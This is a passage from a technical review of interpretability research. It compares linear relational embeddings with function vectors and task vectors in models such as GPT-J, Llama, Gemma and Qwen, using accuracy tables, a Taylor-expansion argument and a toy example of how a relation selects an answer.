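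The vector also raises the probability of answers that fit the country in the query more than that of other capitals, even though it is the same vector for every country. For the query "South Africa", it raised the log probability of "Pret", the first token of Pretoria, by 4.7, but that of "London" by only 1.3.

### The other tasks and their overlap with LRE relations

Todd and colleagues tested 34 more tasks, on which the vectors averaged 46.1% zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Those averages are weak evidence of how well the vectors capture relations, because in GPT-J, 22 of the 34 are mainly tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as naming the last item in a list or finding the person mentioned in a sentence. For the rest, the paper plots accuracy by layer but has no table of scores.

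Hernandez and colleagues published LRE scores for relations that match nine of the tasks: country to capital, country to currency, antonym, past tense, landmark to country, product to company, and a person's instrument, occupation and sport. Todd and colleagues probably excluded the instrument and occupation tasks for GPT-J, since they left out tasks that a model could not do well even with examples, and these two are missing from the 18 vectors that the paper decodes. That leaves seven relations to compare in GPT-J, only three of which have exact zero-shot scores.

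The curves for currency, landmark to country and product to company follow the usual pattern, with a clear gain when the vector is added in the early or middle layers. Todd and colleagues name four tasks on which the vector has little effect in GPT-J: athlete to sport, synonyms, the sentiment of a movie review, and changing a word's first letter to lowercase. A vector can evidently contain a task's possible answers without making the model perform the task. The athlete-to-sport vector decodes to "basketball", "football" and "soccer", yet adding it hardly helps the model name an athlete's sport. The sentiment vector likewise decodes to "positive" and "negative".

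Todd and colleagues report exact figures for a harder version of a few of these relations, in which the query is a list and the model must transform only its last item. For example, given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", it should answer "Paris". The paper uses these tasks to study whether function vectors can be combined by addition, but it also reports the accuracy of ordinary function vectors. Each cell below gives accuracy with the vector and no examples, followed in brackets by accuracy with ten examples and no vector. These scores include queries that the model gets wrong even when given examples.

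| Task on the last item of a list | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 15% (32%) | 73% (86%) | 91% (81%) |
| Product to company | 30% (35%) | 44% (47%) | 34% (49%) |
| Singular to plural | 28% (90%) | 43% (89%) | 69% (98%) |
| Present to past tense | 18% (89%) | 22% (96%) | 93% (98%) |
| Antonym | 2% (25%) | 26% (53%) | 43% (67%) |

Product to company does well by this measure. The vector's scores are low, but examples do not score much higher, so in GPT-J the vector recovers most of what the model can do. The two smaller models handle past tense almost perfectly with examples but poorly with the vector. In Llama 2 70B this gap nearly disappears, so the ranking of tasks depends heavily on the model.

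### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect without choosing attention heads. They give the model a few examples, then a dummy query, such as "Plum", and an arrow meaning "maps to". The task vector is the hidden state at that arrow at some middle layer. The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of the vector. They then run the model on the real query and an arrow, without examples, and replace the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector.

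A function vector is added to the model's hidden state at the last token, while a task vector replaces that state. Replacement discards any information about the query already stored there, so the later layers must retrieve the subject again from its own position. Hendel and colleagues also take the task vector from a single prompt instead of averaging over a hundred, and choose the layer by testing each candidate on separate data.

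Across 18 tasks and seven models, including GPT-J, task vectors kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20% of that accuracy. The GPT-J scores for relations that also have LREs are mostly high. The task vector gave the right capital for 72% of countries, compared with 80% when the prompt had examples, and the right native language for 82% of people, the same as with examples. For antonyms, it scored 68%, compared with 78% with examples, but GPT-J already scored 43% from the bare query, so the vector added only 25 percentage points.

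For past tense, the task vector scored 76%, against 96% with examples. The function vector scored 19.7% in the same model. The two studies used different verbs and prompt formats, and Hendel and colleagues allowed only one-token answers, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The task vector's score and the results from natural sentences make past tense a poor example of a relation that has an accurate LRE but no vector that can trigger it.

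Whether one adds a vector to the hidden state or overwrites the state with it seems to matter a good deal. Todd and colleagues tried adding an average hidden state, which is close to an averaged task vector, but it scored only 9.5% in the zero-shot test, possibly because adding one full hidden state to another leaves the model with a mixture of two prompts.

Hendel and colleagues then tested whether a task vector can override examples that are still in the prompt. They gave the model examples of verbs changing to the past tense, but inserted the vector for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When they gave it examples of the next letter in the alphabet and inserted the vector for capital letters, the model produced the capital letter 77% of the time.

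Task information does not always collect in one place like this. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks such as linear regression, where the model sees pairs of numbers and must infer the rule connecting them. Task vectors emerged and reduced the squared error from about 1.2 for random guessing to about 0.25, but the models did better when given the examples themselves. In deeper models, the information appeared to be spread over several layers. If language models also spread information about some tasks this way, a single vector would fail on those tasks even though the model represents them well.

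### What newer models show

The models in both 2023 studies are now old, and later results are mixed. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of vector on Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, in sizes from 4 to 27 billion parameters. They selected attention heads separately for each task and searched for the best layer, which should have given function vectors a better chance of working than the original procedure. Function vectors worked in Qwen3, but the researchers could not get them to produce zero-shot answers at all in Gemma 3.

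Task vectors did work in the same Gemma 3 models, so the models do hold transferable information about the task. Hidden states in Gemma 3 grow from layer to layer, and Li and colleagues suspect that this growth, combined with how the model normalizes the states, may make function vectors too small to have an effect. They had not yet tested this explanation. If it is right, function vectors in Gemma 3 need the same kind of correction as LREs. Hernandez and colleagues had to multiply the LRE matrix by a constant before it changed the output enough.

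Some later studies build in such a correction. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, which mainly used the older Gemma 2, multiplies the function vector by an adjustable factor and reports the best accuracy over a range of factors and layers. It also extracts the vector from a single prompt, which shows how individual examples affect it. When some examples fit more than one task, the selected heads attend more to those that make the task clear. For instance, "France, Paris" would be ambiguous because Paris is both the capital and the largest city, whereas "Australia, Canberra" would show that the task is to name the capital. When all the examples are clear, as in an ordinary list of capitals, the heads mostly favor the last one.

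Even the more forgiving task vectors fail on some tasks. Li and colleagues asked models to count the colors or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved substantially with 32 examples in the prompt, but in Gemma 3 the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy at every model size. The antonym, capital and product-to-company tasks were not among the consistent failures. English-to-French translation also fell below half at every size in Qwen3, but not in Gemma 3.

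*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), an independent preprint, reports even larger differences between models. It covers 12 tasks in versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Naming a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", succeeded 90% of the time in the base version of Gemma 2 and 9% in the base version of Llama 3.1. Capitalizing a word succeeded 41 to 87% of the time in Llama and Gemma, but less than 10% in Mistral. Past tense (82 to 98%) and plurals (85 to 100%) were among the easiest tasks.

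Those figures are not directly comparable with zero-shot FV accuracy. Nadaf subtracts the average hidden state on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with examples, rather than selecting heads. He reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, and counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the first few tokens. Most importantly, every test prompt names the task, as in "The opposite of x is", so the vector does not have to supply the relation. Accuracy with the vector correlated strongly with accuracy without it (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model), so the vectors worked best where the model could already do much of the task from the prompt alone.

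Function vectors appear to add very little to accuracy in text classification. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, across eight benchmarks including news topics and movie reviews, they raised average accuracy from 60.4% to 61.5% in Llama 2 7B and from 63.5% to 66.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Three quarters of the gain in Llama 3.1 came from one benchmark on types of question. On one set of movie reviews, its accuracy rose only from 86.8% to 87.3%, similar to what Todd and colleagues found for sentiment in GPT-J. Nadaf cites a study of 36 models by Da Silva and colleagues, which found that the reliability of function vectors varies substantially between model families. A ranking of relations by FV accuracy in GPT-J may therefore carry over to other models less well than a ranking by LRE faithfulness.

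## The case that the same relations should be easy in both

On the shared-structure view, LREs and function vectors should succeed on the same relations. This view assumes that by the middle layers, the model's state for France already contains Paris, along with many other facts about France, so the prompt only has to select Paris. If this selection works the same way for every country, one constant vector can do it. And if the subject's state already contains the answer, reading it out should need little non-linear processing.

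This argument combines findings from several research groups. None of them claims that a relation with a faithful LRE should also have an accurate function vector, so the link between the two scores is an inference.

### One function behind both scores

The claim about the subject's state comes from the work on factual recall described earlier, in which early layers add facts about the subject to its state. According to Hernandez and colleagues, by about halfway through the model the state contains what the model needs to answer questions about the subject. Small transformers in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) learn to store facts in a similar way.

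The claim about selection is closest to how Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning. In their account, the model compresses the examples into a vector $\theta$ and then applies a function $f(x; \theta)$ to the query $x$. They made 50 task vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries, and the vectors clustered by task. They do not explain how the later layers use $\theta$.

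Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the subject's hidden state, $v$ the vector that carries the task, and $G(\mathbf{s}, v)$ the final state that the decoder turns into an answer. $G$ is the earlier function $F(\mathbf{s}, c)$ with one added assumption, which is that the rest of the prompt affects the answer only through $v$. Expanding $G$ to second order around an average subject $\mathbf{s}_0$ and an average task vector $v_0$, with $\delta\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0$ and $\delta v = v - v_0$, gives

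$$G(\mathbf{s}, v) \approx G_0 + A\,\delta\mathbf{s} + B\,\delta v + C(\delta\mathbf{s}, \delta v) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\delta\mathbf{s}, \delta\mathbf{s}) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q(\delta v, \delta v)$$

Here $G_0$ is the value at the average point, and $A$ and $B$ are Jacobians. $C$, $P$ and $Q$ contain the second derivatives and correspond to the $xy$, $x^2$ and $y^2$ terms in the expansion of an ordinary function of two numbers.

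Now fix the task at $v_r$. The terms with $B$ and $Q$ become constants, and $C(\delta\mathbf{s}, \delta v_r)$ becomes a matrix $C_r$ times $\delta\mathbf{s}$. Only the term with $P$ is still non-linear in $\mathbf{s}$. If it is small enough to ignore, then

$$G(\mathbf{s}, v_r) \approx W_r\mathbf{s} + b_r$$

$$W_r = A + C_r \qquad\qquad b_r = G_0 + B\,\delta v_r + \tfrac{1}{2}Q(\delta v_r, \delta v_r) - W_r\mathbf{s}_0$$

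This has the form of an LRE whose matrix and constant both depend on the task vector. Replacing the vector for capitals with the vector for currencies would therefore replace one LRE with another.

The expansion alone does not explain why faithfulness is higher for some relations than for others. $P$ does not depend on the task, so ignoring it produces the same error vector for France whether the question is about its capital or its currency. Yet faithfulness in GPT-J is much higher for capitals than for currencies. Terms beyond the second order may account for some of this difference. It may also arise because the margin between the right answer and its competitors is wider in some relations than in others.

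Both tests check only the top token, so an error matters only if it is large enough to make another token score higher than the right answer. The two methods approximate in different ways. The LRE ignores the curvature in $G$, while the function vector replaces the full effect of the examples with the average output of a few attention heads. If the subject's state strongly favors the right answer, both approximations can be quite inaccurate and still give that answer. This is the best reason to expect the two scores to correlate.

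However, a Taylor expansion is reliable only near its expansion point, and adding a function vector is not a small change. The derivation therefore shows only how the scores could be linked.

### A toy example of selection

The numbers below are invented. Each token gets one score from the subject's state and another from the task vector, and the model outputs the token with the highest total. The capital vector adds 6 to every capital city, and the father vector adds 6 to every man's first name. The second subject is an actor whose father is called Robert.

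| Subject and task | Token | From the subject | From the task vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital | Paris | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | Rome | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| | French | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| | wine | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Actor, father | John | 1.3 | 6 | 7.3 |
| | David | 1.1 | 6 | 7.1 |
| | Robert | 1.0 | 6 | 7.0 |
| | film | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Without a task vector, the top token for France is "French". The capital vector raises Paris above the other things the model associates with France, and because the subject adds little to Rome's score, Paris scores highest by 4 points. The same vector would work for Italy, where the subject would give Rome the high score. The father vector also raises the right kind of token, but it raises every name equally. The actor's state hardly distinguishes Robert from other names, so a more common name scores highest.

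An LRE has the same two parts, with the subject term in place of the third column and the anchor in place of the fourth. So in this example, both approximations succeed on capitals and fail on fathers. But the tests include only fathers that the model names correctly from a full prompt, so the model must be doing something beyond this addition. An LRE would miss that extra step, but a function vector might still trigger it because the later layers run as usual. The shared-structure view depends on this rarely happening.

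Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, measured something similar to the toy example in real language models, mainly the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. They gave the model prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and calculated how much each attention head directly raised the score of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

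Some attention heads, called relation heads, attend mainly to the words that express the relation. On prompts about capitals, these heads raised the scores of many cities by amounts that hardly depended on the country. Subject heads attend mainly to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, whatever the relation. One still raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt was about his country. Most of these contributions could not produce the right answer alone, but their sum favored it.

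Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which do both jobs. In these heads, even the contribution from the relation's words often favored the right answer, because information about the subject had already reached those words. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The study used prompts that name the relation and did not test function vectors, so it supports the selection part of the argument but not the claim that adding one vector can do the selecting.

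### When adding a constant is not enough

In the toy example, the task vector changes only the constant. This cannot work for two relations with the same possible answers, such as country of birth and country of death. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States, but a vector that raises every country's score equally would give the same answer to both questions. The task therefore also has to change how the model reads the subject's state, which the matrix $C_r$ in the derivation allows.

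*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* provides evidence that the matrices of many relations can share one structure of this kind. It describes a single trained tensor, a three-way array of numbers, that turns a relation's vector into that relation's matrix. Separate matrices for the 47 relations in GPT-J require about 788 million numbers. Shared tensors with fewer than a million numbers reproduced the right answers better than these matrices did, although this comparison used the same facts for training and scoring. Passing the relation vector through a small non-linear network before the tensor made the results worse, which fits the derivation, where the matrix depends linearly on the task vector.

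This is partly because different relations often rely on the same broad property. When the researchers applied the map for one relation to the subjects of another, several pairs scored above 0.7. For example, the maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics overlapped. This suggests that the maps extract properties such as "gender" or "country" rather than one exact relation.

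The tensor was trained on correct answers, so its success shows that a compact description exists, but not that GPT-J computes answers this way. The relation vectors were also not function vectors. On held-out facts from a larger set of 79 relations, average faithfulness was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

### Predicting faithfulness without knowing the relation

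If the subject's state determines how easily a model retrieves an answer, it should be possible to predict faithfulness from that state without knowing the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with the readout mentioned earlier, which they call an entity lens. For each subject $e$, they take the hidden state $\mathbf{s}_e$ under the prompt "{} is known for". They also compute Jacobians $J_i$ for several reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries, under the same prompt. Their main version of the lens is

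$$\text{CEL}(e) = \text{mean}_i\big[J_i(\mathbf{s}_e - \mathbf{s}_i)\big]$$

Decoding this vector ranks every token by how much more strongly the model associates it with France than with the reference countries. A simpler version drops the subtraction and uses $\text{mean}_i[J_i\mathbf{s}_e]$. This is an LRE's subject term under a neutral prompt, without the anchor or the scaling constant.

In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank of the model's own answer was about 7 for a country's capital, about 5,000 for a person's father and about 32,000 for a company's chief executive. The correlation with faithfulness reported earlier (0.7355 before rounding) uses these median ranks. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when each type of subject was left out in turn, and it remained after controlling for the number of subjects per answer and answer frequency.

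As an independent check, they had the model write 90 tokens after "{} is best known for" and after a second neutral prompt, then searched both texts for the right answer. A city's country appeared 96% of the time, but a person's father only 11%. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the right answer in its top five.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity largely depends on what a subject's representation already encodes. This conclusion is close to the first half of the shared-structure argument, but the evidence has several weaknesses.

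The lens's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 over seven models. It was lowest in GPT-J, which is also the model with the most data for comparing LREs with function vectors. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's state directly predicted faithfulness better than the lens did, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.79. This makes the lens itself less important, but it does not count against the view, since direct decoding also uses no information about the relation.

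The wording of the neutral prompt also matters. In Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave a correlation of 0.34. Adding a line break at the start, to correct unusually large hidden states, raised it to 0.66. Across eight prompts, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73. The researchers tried these variations after seeing the low initial result, so the figure for Qwen3 8B may be somewhat too high.

The lens also does much worse at predicting which facts within a relation an LRE will get right. If the answer's prominence in the subject's state explains success, the LRE should most easily recover the capitals that rank highest in the lens. But within relations, the median correlation between the two was only 0.235, and for universities it was −0.401. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens returned a token related to whistleblowing,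 apparently because of a law firm called Thommessen. They did not test function vectors, and they acknowledge that their main result is a correlation and does not show that LREs use the information the lens reads.

### Swapping anchors between relations

An experiment in the same study is more directly relevant to selection. If the anchor of an LRE encodes the relation and the subject term encodes the model's information about the subject, the anchor for capitals should still produce capitals when paired with another relation's subject term.

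Rohweder and colleagues tested this with two pairs of relations, using the same subjects within each pair. One pair was a country's capital and its largest city, for the 22 countries described earlier where the two differ. The other was an athlete's sport and playing position, for 24 athletes. The table gives the number of subjects for which each combination produced the right answer. Every column uses the anchor for the relation named at the left.

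| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Paired relation's subject term | Entity lens | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The capital anchor produced 12 correct capitals with the subject term for largest cities, as many as with its own subject term. The unmodified LRE also got 11 of these right. The anchor alone produced none, so, as in the toy example, it determines which of the country's associations is output but does not contain the answers.

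The choice of reference subjects had little effect on these results. When the researchers re-estimated the anchors from 500 random sets of references, the swapped combination averaged 9.7 capitals and the original LRE averaged 10.7. The differences were similarly small for the other three relations.

However, the subject terms are not fully interchangeable. The capital anchor yielded only 6 capitals with the subject term from a prompt about currency, and 7 with the entity lens as the subject term. For sports and positions, though, the lens did nearly as well as the original subject term. So the relation in the prompt also affects how the model reads a country's state, as the matrix $C_r$ would allow.

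The test covers only four relations, all of which an LRE handles at least moderately well. The father and mother relations would have been a harder test because the answers are all people's names, but their LREs almost never give the right answer, so there was nothing to preserve. The researchers also chose the scaling constant after looking at an earlier version of the experiment with many of the same subjects.

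### How an anchor resembles a function vector

An anchor and a function vector are both constants shared by every subject of a relation. Both indicate which relation the model should apply, and neither needs to contain the answer for a particular subject. In the derivation, the constant $b_r$ includes $B\,\delta v_r$, which is roughly the task vector after it passes through the later layers. If that is right, the difference between the anchors for capitals and largest cities should resemble the difference between the two function vectors after those layers, which could be tested directly.

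The main difference between the anchor and a function vector is where they act. The anchor is part of the final state, and only the decoder comes after it, so it must raise the scores of possible answers directly. A function vector is added much earlier. Todd and colleagues found that adding it in late layers has much less effect, which supports their view that it triggers non-linear computation in later layers. A function vector can thus work without directly raising the scores of any answers, as long as later layers can use it.

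Decoding function vectors suggests that they contain information about both the possible answers and the relation itself. The function vector for capitals decodes mostly to names of capitals, as a typical anchor would. Hendel and colleagues found "Paris" and "London" in their task vector for capitals in LLaMA 13B, but also "capital" and "cities". *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* reports that fine-tuning shifts the balance toward words for the relation. The fine-tuned vector for plurals decodes to "plural", but the original does not. A vector that mainly encodes the word "plural" could not serve as an anchor, because it would not raise the score of "cats". Function vectors therefore probably resemble anchors most closely for relations such as capitals, where they already favor possible answers.

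An earlier experiment falls between the two cases. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the kind of constant offset that researchers had found between word vectors. They decoded GPT-2 Medium's hidden state at each of its 24 layers while the model answered a question about Poland's capital. The top token was "Poland" until one MLP in the late layers added a vector that changed the top token to "Warsaw".

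They saved that vector and used it to replace the outputs of the last few MLPs on new prompts. These prompts were strings of unrelated words that repeated a country's name, with no question about its capital. With "China" as the country, the vector made "Beijing" the top prediction. It produced the right capital for 21.3% of countries and typically raised the capital's rank from about tenth to third. Similar vectors capitalized 53.5% of words but gave the right past tense for only 7.8% of verbs. On ordinary questions about capitals without examples, the vector raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%.

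This shows that a constant taken from one prompt can sometimes supply a relation even near the end of the model, where little further processing is possible. The effect on capitals and past tense was weaker in GPT-J, although Merullo and colleagues note that the best settings may differ between models. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests another reason simple offsets often fail. Hidden states also encode spelling and other surface features, so arithmetic on word meanings works well only after isolating the part of the state that encodes meaning.

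Merullo and colleagues found their mechanism only in relations where each subject has its own answer, such as capitals. They saw no sign of it for a country's language or a person's nationality, where many subjects share an answer. In GPT-J, however, LREs score as high on language as on capitals. So at least for this late-acting kind of vector, the relations a constant can supply don't always match those an affine map can decode.

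## The case that the two can come apart

On the separate-steps view, a relation can score high on one test and low on the other. FV accuracy could exceed faithfulness if the vector triggers a computation that no affine map reproduces. Faithfulness could exceed FV accuracy if an affine map exists for a relation but no single vector makes the model apply it. Most evidence for either case comes from experiments on other questions.

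### What the antonym argument rules out

Todd and colleagues wanted to know whether a function vector is just another offset of the kind found between word vectors. Their first argument against this uses antonyms. Suppose that adding $v$ to the vector $w$ for "big" gave the vector $w'$ for "small". "Big" is also the antonym of "small", so adding $v$ again should lead back:

$$w + v = w' \qquad\qquad w' + v = w$$

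Substituting the first equation into the second gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v$ must be zero and the two words would have the same vector. The same contradiction arises for any cyclic relation, meaning one that leads back to its starting point when repeated. Yet one function vector makes GPT-J give the right antonym for 48.2% of words, so Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector does not work as an offset.

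An affine map has no such difficulty. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, the first for its end of a scale and the second for which scale it is. Let "big" be (1, 3), "small" (−1, 3), "hot" (1, 5) and "cold" (−1, 5). The offset from "big" to "small" is (−2, 0), which takes "small" to (−3, 3) instead of back to "big". But the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

reverses the first number and keeps the second, so it swaps "big" with "small" and "hot" with "cold". The argument therefore rules out offsets but not LREs. In fact, the LRE for antonyms in GPT-J has a faithfulness of 0.69.

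The argument also assumes that "small" has the same vector as a query and as an answer. In GPT-J, the function vector enters at layer 9 and the decoder reads the answer after layer 28, so the two vectors for "small" need not match. The contradiction also disappears if the state for "big" already contains "small" among its associations, as the shared-structure view assumes.

### Vectors rebuilt from their decoded tokens

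The second argument is that a function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. The evidence comes from the substitute vectors described earlier, which decode to the same top 100 tokens as the originals. Todd and colleagues also built substitutes that match the originals over the whole vocabulary. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
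|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalize a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The collapse on antonyms is expected if a vector can only make certain words more likely. Antonyms and synonyms come from the same set of words, so raising the scores of those words does not determine which of the two the model gives. Capitals are a distinct kind of answer, so a vector can raise their scores while the country's hidden state favors the right one. The rebuilt vector still succeeds on 58.1% of countries. For this relation, the result supports the selection account more than Todd and colleagues' account.

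A less interesting explanation is that 100 tokens can cover a large share of the capitals, since the task has only 197 countries, but only a tiny share of all capitalized words or past-tense verbs. The recovery on capitalization with the full vocabulary fits this. The drop on capitals, from 58.1% to 29.0%, does not, but both figures varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points) that the drop may not be real.

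The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a full-vocabulary substitute that works may be nearly a copy of the function vector. The decoder turns a few thousand numbers into about 50,000 scores, so a vector that matched every score exactly would have to point in nearly the same direction as the original.

### Why function vectors stop working in late layers

A function vector's effect drops to nearly zero in the late layers, most sharply in the largest models. This suggests that the vector is not an offset that leads directly to the answer, since such an offset should work at any layer because hidden states carry an added vector forward to the decoder. By contrast, the vectors that Merullo and colleagues extracted work best in late layers and hardly at all in early ones.

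The drop supports Todd and colleagues' view that the vector needs later layers to work, but those layers may still process the subject in a nearly affine way. Geva and colleagues traced a route in which attention heads in the upper layers carry the answer from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. A vector added after those heads have run cannot affect what they carry, even if that is a linear function of the subject's state. The vector's size could also matter, because a vector of fixed size has less influence at later layers when hidden states grow from layer to layer, as they do in Gemma 3.

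Todd and colleagues give three arguments to distinguish function vectors from offsets. The arguments do this fairly well, but they leave open whether the computation that the vector triggers is close to affine.

### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Nadaf's study of 12 tasks in six models compares how well function vectors trigger a task with how well a simple decoder, the logit lens, recovers the answer. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization to a hidden state from a middle layer and converts the result into vocabulary scores, as if the state came from the last layer. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could decode the answer but the function vector failed.

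He counted a vector as working if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and an answer as readable if the lens ranked it in the top ten for more than 10% of inputs at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector and the lens both succeeded in 58 and both failed in one. The lens alone succeeded in three, and the vector alone in ten. The pattern in the paper's title therefore does occur, but it is not the usual case.

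The most striking example is country to capital in the base version of Llama 3.1. The vector reached 88% with the best of eight prompt wordings (66.5% on average), but the capital appeared in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of inputs. In Nadaf's results for English to Spanish in the base version of Mistral, the lens scored 100% and the vector 92%, which contradicts his claim that steering accuracy equals or exceeds lens accuracy for every task and model.

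A failure of the logit lens is weak evidence that an LRE would fail. An LRE applies a matrix and a constant fitted to the relation, whereas the lens uses neither, so it can recover an answer only if the state is already in a form the decoder can use. Hernandez and colleagues tried a method close to the lens, decoding the subject's state directly, and it did worse than the LRE. The lens also decodes the state at the prompt's last token, while an LRE starts from the subject's state. Capitals have one of the most faithful LREs in GPT-J, so a low lens score for capitals in Llama is no reason to think that the relation is non-linear.

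Another weakness of the lens scores is that Nadaf took them from prompts without the added vector. Llama named the capital on only 8% of those prompts, so there was little for the lens to detect. Even with the vector added, the lens detected the capital at most 7.8% of the time. This is odd, because at the last layer the lens shows the model's own next-token scores. The likely reason is that the steered model often produced another token first. Nadaf's accuracy measure accepts an answer anywhere in the first five tokens, but the lens checks only the next one.

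Nadaf also tried two more flexible decoders. The first rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state before decoding but, unlike an LRE's matrix, cannot combine different numbers. It recovered the answer in only one additional case. The second is a small neural network trained to predict answers from hidden states and tested on new inputs. To check that it had not just learned which answers are common, Nadaf trained an identical network on shuffled answers and compared the two.

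This network recovered five of the ten cases where only the vector had worked. For capitals in Llama it reached 39.6% at layer 2, against 12.5% for the shuffled version. Nadaf overstates the result when he describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder he tried. Three concern the colors of objects, where there are only about eight possible answers and the test allows ten guesses, so the shuffled version scored as high as the real one. The network was also trained on fewer than 80 different inputs per task, each in eight wordings, so it could hardly learn to produce an answer that did not belong to one of them. On plurals in the base version of Gemma 2 it scored zero, while the plain lens scored 80%. Fitting an LRE avoids this problem because its matrix comes from the model's derivatives rather than from a list of answers.

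The vectors themselves provide better evidence that they trigger a computation. When Nadaf decoded them, on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers for the task. Correct answers were rare even for past-tense and plural vectors that worked more than 90% of the time. The vectors also worked best in early layers. For capitals in Llama, the best layer averaged 6.5 out of 32, which leaves about 25 layers to turn the vector's effect into an answer. In GPT-J, however, the function vector for the past tense decodes to past-tense verbs, so the two kinds of vector may work somewhat differently.

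The computation in those 25 layers could still be affine in the subject. Testing this would require fitting LREs for the same tasks in the same models, which Nadaf did not do.

### The argument that task vectors are rank-one maps

Some theory supports the opposite mismatch, where an affine map exists but no vector triggers it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single worked example, which the model forms by combining the examples in the prompt.

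They derive this for a simplified transformer that has only linear attention layers and learns to predict $y = Wx$ from pairs of $x$ and $y$. Earlier work had shown that the best one-layer model of this kind estimates the unknown matrix from its $n$ examples and applies the estimate to the query:

$$\hat{W} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top} \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \hat{W}x$$

If the examples are varied enough, this sum can approximate any matrix. A task vector contains only one weighted blend of the inputs, $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, and the matching blend of the outputs, $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. With the examples gone, the prediction becomes

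$$\hat{y} \propto \bar{y}\,(\bar{x}^{\top}x)$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so every output is a multiple of $\bar{y}$, and the query affects only the output's size and sign. A matrix with this property has rank one.

A rank-one matrix $W$ can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ only if $y$ equals $x$ or $-x$. Suppose $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. All outputs of $W$ are multiples of one vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The matrix of an LRE can have a much higher rank, so it has no such restriction.

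Taken literally, the rank-one limit rules out simple tasks that task vectors usually perform correctly. If every output is a multiple of $\bar{y}$, a linear decoder can give at most two top answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones. Such a model could not turn each letter into its capital, but Dong and colleagues found that task vectors in Llama 7B do this 91% of the time. Real models have MLPs and non-linear attention, and the query's own state also contributes to the output. The theorem can therefore suggest which tasks might be hard for a single vector, but it does not prove that they are.

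The claim that a task vector acts like one example fits small models better than large ones. In linear transformers that Dong and colleagues trained, the vector did about as well as one example. In Llama 13B, the vector did about as well as one example on factual knowledge (68.8% against 69.5%) but much better on word forms (85.2% against 56.2%).

### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested the limit in a real model by combining tasks with their inverses. One such prompt maps "a" to "A", "B" to "b" and "c" to "C", so "D" should give "d". They call these bijection tasks because each item has exactly one partner. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of task vectors in Llama 7B, followed in brackets by the accuracy with ten examples.

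| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 91% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 55% (100%) |
| Present to "-ing" form | 95% (99%) | 97% (100%) | 41% (80%) |
| Present to past tense | 91% (98%) | 96% (99%) | 33% (52%) |
| Singular to plural | 78% (88%) | 89% (94%) | 51% (76%) |
| English to French | 84% (83%) | 70% (82%) | 35% (54%) |
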